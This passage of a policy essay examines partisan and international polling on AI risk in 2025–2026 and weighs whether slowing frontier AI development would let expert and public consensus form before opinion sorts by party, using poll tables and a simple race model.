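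The Report could still influence opinion indirectly, through journalists and officials who read it. Two findings suggest that any influence might differ by party. Eom and colleagues found that the parties agreed about the risks of AI but differed in whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The Fox News poll suggests that many Republicans are wary of international cooperation on AI rules, and the Report is an international document that the United States no longer officially supports. However, neither poll measured how people would react to the Report.

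### Opinion in other countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across the 25 countries.

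These results are more than a year old and predate the incidents of 2026, but they show that people can react very differently to the same technology. Italians were about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned. Access to the scientific findings cannot explain this difference, because the first *International AI Safety Report* had appeared that January and was available in all of these countries. Differences in economic hopes, trust in government or experience with technology might explain it, but the survey doesn't establish which.

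People also differ in whom they trust to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to do so effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans were split about their own country, with 44% having a lot or some trust in it and 47% having little or none.

### Whether American views have hardened

American views on AI do not meet the definition of hardening, at least on the questions that researchers have tested properly, because people's answers still change even where the partisan gap lasts. The Annenberg surveys provide the best test because 1,241 people, 93% of the original group, answered in both the spring and the summer of 2026.

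| Answer | Dem., spring | Dem., summer | Rep., spring | Rep., summer | Gap, spring | Gap, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18 | 15 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7 | 5 |

All three gaps persisted over the four months, though that is a short time, and none of them grew. However, opposition to data centres rose by 15 points among Republicans, slightly more than among Democrats. With about 510 Republicans in each survey, and after accounting for survey weighting, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 8 points. Opposition also rose by 12.5 points among people of all parties who answered both surveys, so the rise did not come from a change in who took part.

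By September, when Trump was blaming Democrats for the campaign against data centres, a *New York Times* and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters found that 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building them, according to Stan. That 28-point gap is wider than the 15-point gap Annenberg found in the summer. However, Annenberg asked about data centres in people's own area, while the newspaper asked about data centres to power AI in general, so comparing the two gaps does not establish that Republicans had followed Trump.

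Individual opinions also seem fairly unsettled. The correlation between people's answers in the two Annenberg surveys was 0.64 for AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. For data centres, this means that answers in the first survey account for only about 30% of the variation in the second. Some of the remaining variation is due to carelessness or misunderstanding, but people with firm convictions would probably have answered more consistently.

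Opposition to data centres is a weak measure of concern about the gravest risks of AI, because someone can turn against a data centre over a higher electricity bill without learning anything about whether people might lose control of AI. The YouGov series gives some reason to worry that conservatives may have stopped responding to evidence about those risks. They were as worried about AI ending humanity in 2026 as in 2023, despite three years of rapid progress and many expert warnings. But the figures would look the same if some conservatives had become more worried and others less, or if warnings from experts and reassurance from politicians had cancelled each other out.

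The Annenberg researchers could test this directly at little extra cost, because they already survey the same people repeatedly and know each person's party. They would only need to give a random half of them a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* to read, and add a question about trust in its writers.

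## Whether slowing AI development would let shared understanding form first

Americans' views on AI still change from one survey to the next, so a slowdown might give people time to reach a shared view of the risks before their opinions harden. This argument depends on five premises:

1. People's views on AI risk are still open.
2. Experts would agree more if they had more time.
3. Their agreement would reach the public before the parties divide.
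4. A slowdown would supply that time.
5. The slowdown would not itself divide people.

All five have to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, and thinks they are independent of one another, should give the whole argument a chance of

*0.8⁵ = 33%*

Different people defend different premises, and the best-known supporters of a slowdown want one mainly for another reason.

### What the proposals would slow down

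On 12 September 2026, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that the technology threatened humanity, and Dario Amodei, the company's head, had published a plan for slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three international agreements that Amodei proposes, from the easiest to the hardest:

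- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump are obstacles to such a limit.

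White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Amodei wants to slow down mainly because AI models are improving faster than safeguards and governance can keep up. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. More time would help engineers and lawmakers even if public opinion never changed, so the five premises matter only for the further claim that a slowdown would bring the public together.

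Other proposals would stop development only under certain conditions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed plans for treaties and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed limits run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a 10,000-fold range. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a treaty under which a network of government safety institutes would audit models above the limit and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

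### Acting on thin evidence or waiting for more

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem behind all these plans the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that if governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. The first edition also warned that a sudden leap in what AI can do might make it impossible to reduce the risk. Neither edition recommends whether to act early or wait.

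A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a precaution costs £10 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs £1,000 billion. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research would show whether it is. If the danger is real, the disaster has a 20% chance of happening during that year.

*average saving from waiting = 0.9 × £10 billion = £9 billion*

*average loss from waiting = 0.1 × 0.2 × £1,000 billion = £20 billion*

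The government should act now. But if the disaster would cost only £100 billion, the average loss from waiting falls to £2 billion, and the government should wait for the research. A slowdown makes waiting less risky because it lowers the chance that a disaster happens before the evidence arrives. But it is also a costly precaution, and governments would have to adopt it on the same limited evidence.

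*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that early precautions are more likely to backfire, but argues against waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. It proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until more is known about the capabilities behind them. This approach depends on safety research speeding up enough to reveal the deferred risks before they cause harm.

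*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against demanding the same evidence for every rule. Rules that make companies more transparent help produce evidence, so postponing them for lack of evidence is counterproductive. This seems right, and it means that governments can decide separately for each rule whether to act or wait.

Much also depends on whether governments must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Luca Righetti expects the burden to fall on governments, and recommends designing tests that would clearly persuade both policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the burden to fall on developers. When the evidence is unclear, development continues under Righetti's approach and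 stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

Agreeing on conditions in advance is a partial solution. Many companies have published "if-then" commitments, which state what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an OpenAI framework that requires the company to halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until its safeguards meet a set standard. A study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

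### Whether views are still open

The political scientist Matthew Levendusky thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians will do about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which respondents judged whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said there would have been no real difference, the highest share for any area. AI regulation also had the smallest partisan gap in the share who thought Harris would have done better, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

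But 65 points is still a large gap, slightly wider than the 62-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether humans cause global warming. The global warming question is about a fact, though, while the AI question is about politicians. People mostly answer the question about Harris and Trump according to which of them they like, so the result shows less about AI than about how readily voters would follow their leaders if the leaders took clear and opposite positions on it.

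Views on the danger itself are much closer together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt. The premise that views are still open is therefore fairly well supported for AI's risks, but less so for which politicians should manage them.

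### Whether experts would agree if they had time

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates three tasks that people often treat as one: producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Many researchers produce evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it, but Bommasani, writing before the UN set up its AI panel, found no established process for forming a consensus. AI researchers have rarely needed one, since little used to depend on whether they agreed. If this is right, experts disagree partly because nobody has organised them to settle their differences, and a slowdown alone would not change that.

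There is some evidence that organised effort can build shared understanding among experts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The first version, a year earlier, covered only research priorities. The new one adds ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The experts widened their agreement within 15 months, without a slowdown in AI development.

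Researchers have made less progress on estimating how likely a catastrophe is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement even on which methods to use. Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of a reactor disaster since 1975 by breaking it down into smaller failures, such as a broken pump, and combining their probabilities. This requires a fairly complete list of the ways a reactor can fail. Nobody has such a list for AI systems that can do almost any task on a computer. Experts dispute both how an AI catastrophe would unfold and what numbers to put into the calculation.

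Estimates do not always converge with time. The National Academy of Sciences' estimates of ozone loss rose and then fell between 1976 and 1982. A slowdown of a few years would probably help experts agree on how to test and manage AI systems. It is much less likely to help them agree on the probability of human extinction, which is what the public most needs guidance on.

### Three clocks

The argument for a slowdown treats time as one thing, but three processes run at separate speeds.

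| Clock | What sets its pace | How fast it can move |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Investment, computing power, research | The length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Scientific assessment | Access to evidence, experts' time, review procedures | The *International AI Safety Report* appears about once a year |
| Party politics | Elections, leaders' interests, events | Trump called AI risks a hoax two days after the companies endorsed a slower pace |

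A slowdown would directly affect only AI capability, but it would help assessors indirectly because their reports would go out of date more slowly. If the pace halved, the length of tasks AI can complete would double every eight to fourteen months. It would then grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 between yearly reports, compared with 3.3 to 8 at the current pace. Assessors would be describing systems closer to the ones their readers use. They would still need companies to share their data, and experts would still need to meet and argue.

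Slowing AI development would not slow party politics. The next US presidential election is in 2028 however fast AI advances, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had already become prominent in major races before the midterm elections of November 2026. Politicians can also take positions on AI without waiting for a new model or report.

Slower progress in AI might slow political polarization a little if politicians use AI to shape opinion. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies, can pay to change people's minds, and does not know which policy it will want next year. If 90% of the public supports its current policy and the group then changes course, it has to win over 40% of the public to reach an even split. If only 51% supports the policy, it has to win over 1%. A divided public is cheaper to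 steer, so a single ruling group in the model never moves opinion further from an even split. Better AI makes persuasion cheaper, so the public divides sooner.

The result is less clear when two rival groups take turns in power. Each then has a reason to build support that its rival cannot easily overturn, which can make the public more united. Kunievsky's model also measures only how evenly the public is split, so a 50–50 split within each party would count as complete polarisation, even with no gap between the parties. It contains no data on what politicians do. The model is a reason to think that more capable AI could speed up partisan sorting, but it offers little basis for estimating by how much.

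### A race between assessment and sorting

Suppose that two events might happen in any year. Experts might produce a settled assessment of AI risk, or opinion might sort by party. Assessment arrives at rate *a* and sorting at rate *s*. A rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years. In any short period, each event has a chance of happening that is proportional to its rate, so the probability that assessment comes first is its share of the total:

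*probability that assessment comes first = a ÷ (a + s)*

All the rates in the table are invented.

| | a | s | Assessment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Assessment twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Sorting half as fast | 0.2 | 0.15 | 57% |
| Both twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |

The probability that shared understanding forms first depends only on the ratio of the rate of assessment to the rate of political sorting. If a slowdown doubled the rate of assessment but also drew enough political attention to double the rate of sorting, the probability would stay at 40%. It would also stay at 40% if both rates halved, though either event would take longer.

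A pause that lasts for a fixed time helps less, because both events may still be years away when it ends. The chance that assessment arrives during a pause of *T* years, and before sorting does, is

*a ÷ (a + s) × (1 − e^(−(a + s) × T))*

At the starting rates, this is 25% for a two-year pause and 9% for a six-month pause.

The formulas so far leave out AI capability, the only thing a slowdown directly changes. If AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe arrive at rate *c*, the chance that a settled assessment comes before both sorting and such systems is *a ÷ (a + s + c)*.

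| | No slowdown (c = 0.5) | Slowdown halves the rate (c = 0.25) | Development stops (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment at its starting rate (a = 0.2) | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| Assessment twice as fast (a = 0.4) | 33% | 42% | 57% |

With these numbers, even stopping AI development permanently would raise the chance of shared understanding forming first only to 40%, because the parties could still divide before then. Doubling the pace of assessment would raise the chance more than halving the pace of AI development, and doing both would raise it more than either alone. Other rates would give a different ranking. A slowdown would matter most if dangerous systems were very close and the parties were slow to divide.

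The model makes several assumptions, and some of them are plainly unrealistic:

- **Each event happens at a single moment.** In reality, both expert agreement and sorting develop gradually.
- **The rates stay constant.** After ten years of research, experts are no closer to a settled assessment than when they started.
- **The events do not influence each other.** In reality, a politician may attack an assessment as soon as it appears, which would make publication a cause of sorting.
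- **The public accepts an assessment at once.** The acceptance lag is zero, although IPCC reports had little visible effect on public belief.
- **Whichever event comes first is permanent.** An assessment that arrives before sorting prevents it for good.

The argument's last assumption is its weakest. The IPCC had already published its first report when the parties divided over climate change. Even if expert agreement on AI reached the public before the parties divided, they might still divide a few years later.

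### Whether a slowdown would itself divide people

A pause in AI development had more support than opposition in the Politico poll, but Harris voters were keener on it than Trump voters. Landymore gives these figures:

| | Harris voters | Trump voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has at least a moderate chance of destroying humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
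| Companies should keep building powerful AI for its benefits | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

Among all Americans, 48% favoured a pause. Later in September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so some people evidently want companies to slow down but not stop.

Trump voters were almost evenly split between pausing and building, so rejecting a pause had not yet become a matter of loyalty for Republicans. Politico published the poll two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, but most of the interviews probably took place before he made it.

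Support for slowing AI development depends heavily on how pollsters bring up China. In December 2025, Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development of AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. That question did not ask voters to accept a downside. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that did, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

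The September Politico poll covered a similar trade-off, with a less favourable result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump voters were particularly likely to give high priority to keeping the lead.

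Opinion may have changed between April and September, but the questions also differed. "Stricter regulation" might mean safety tests that barely delay anything, while "slowing down" directly means losing ground in a race. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said competing with China was a highly important goal for the government, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. People give less weight to competing with China when they rate each goal separately than when they have to choose between goals.

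Advocates of a slowdown do not all come from one party. Elon Musk, a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, endorsed Amodei's call. An agreement that also bound China would answer the main Republican objection, though Amodei admits it would be difficult to reach.

Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because much of the conservative criticism of the science dates from the Kyoto Protocol, a costly international commitment. A binding slowdown would also have visible costs, and Trump already opposes one because of China. The weakest of the five premises seems to be that a slowdown would not divide people. It would be safer for leaders of both parties to agree on the terms before anyone imposes a slowdown, but to agree they would need some of the shared understanding that the slowdown is supposed to create.

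### Other objections to buying time

Opponents can also use a delay to organise. The companies behind the Global Climate Coalition organised a year before the IPCC's first report. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be record-breaking offerings, although OpenAI has said it will not do so in 2026 while it works on safety. If millions of people own shares in AI companies, a slowdown will cost them money and give them a reason to resist it. But the number of shareholders, suppliers and data-centre builders grows with the industry, so waiting to impose a slowdown could also strengthen the opposition.

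A second objection is that some evidence comes only from more capable systems. Nobody could have studied how AI agents break into other companies' computers before agents could do it. A long pause might leave experts arguing about hypothetical systems, with no new evidence to settle the dispute.

This is partly true, but assessors are also far behind on systems that already exist. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have more capable AI systems internally than they release. Outside experts could learn from these without anyone building a new model. Other evidence takes time and widespread use to gather. In one medical study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models that did well on standard tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A slowdown would give researchers time to collect more such evidence before new models replaced the ones they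 were studying.

Governments also probably don't need a shared understanding before they act. They agreed to limit CFCs while scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. The latest Singapore Consensus says that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Majorities of both parties already think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Waiting for consensus before adopting basic safety rules could therefore waste an opportunity.

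Consensus matters more for costly measures that have to last decades. A government can pass a law with a narrow majority, but the next government can repeal it, as Britain's Conservatives have promised to do with the Climate Change Act. A slowdown lasting many years would need support from both parties to survive elections. A slowdown of a few months would not need that support, but it would do little to help a shared understanding form.

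### Measures that need no slowdown

**Faster assessment** is the change the argument depends on most. The UN panel's short briefs already appear within months of an event. Bommasani would add regular attempts to reach consensus at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. As in the IPCC, experts would discuss their disagreements at length instead of voting, and would record any they could not resolve. The main weakness is that the conference relies heavily on money from the AI industry, which threatens its independence. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

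Requiring AI developers to disclose more would give assessors better information. Developers often withhold their training data, safety problems and internal test results, partly for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, under which regulators or approved researchers could see details that the public could not. The European Union, California and South Korea have passed laws requiring some transparency, but Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge their effects.

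One of the most useful parts of Amodei's plan does not require anyone to slow down. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Evaluators could then study the strongest internal models before the public sees them. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, so a legal right of access would be stronger.

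**Messengers from both parties** could delay partisan sorting, while faster assessment and disclosure would not. Republican messengers were effective in the climate experiments, but no single institution could fill that role for AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Levendusky argues that either party could gain by convincing voters that it has the right approach. That gives politicians a reason to speak about AI, but also to attack what the other party says.

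These measures cost much less than a slowdown and are easier to reverse if the risks turn out to be small. They would also remain useful if governments later slowed development, because a pause would accomplish little if experts had no access to the systems and no process for reaching agreement. But none of them would delay a dangerous AI system. If such a system could arrive within a year or two, better reports and more messengers might come too late, and the reason for a slowdown would be the danger itself, whether or not the public had reached a shared understanding.
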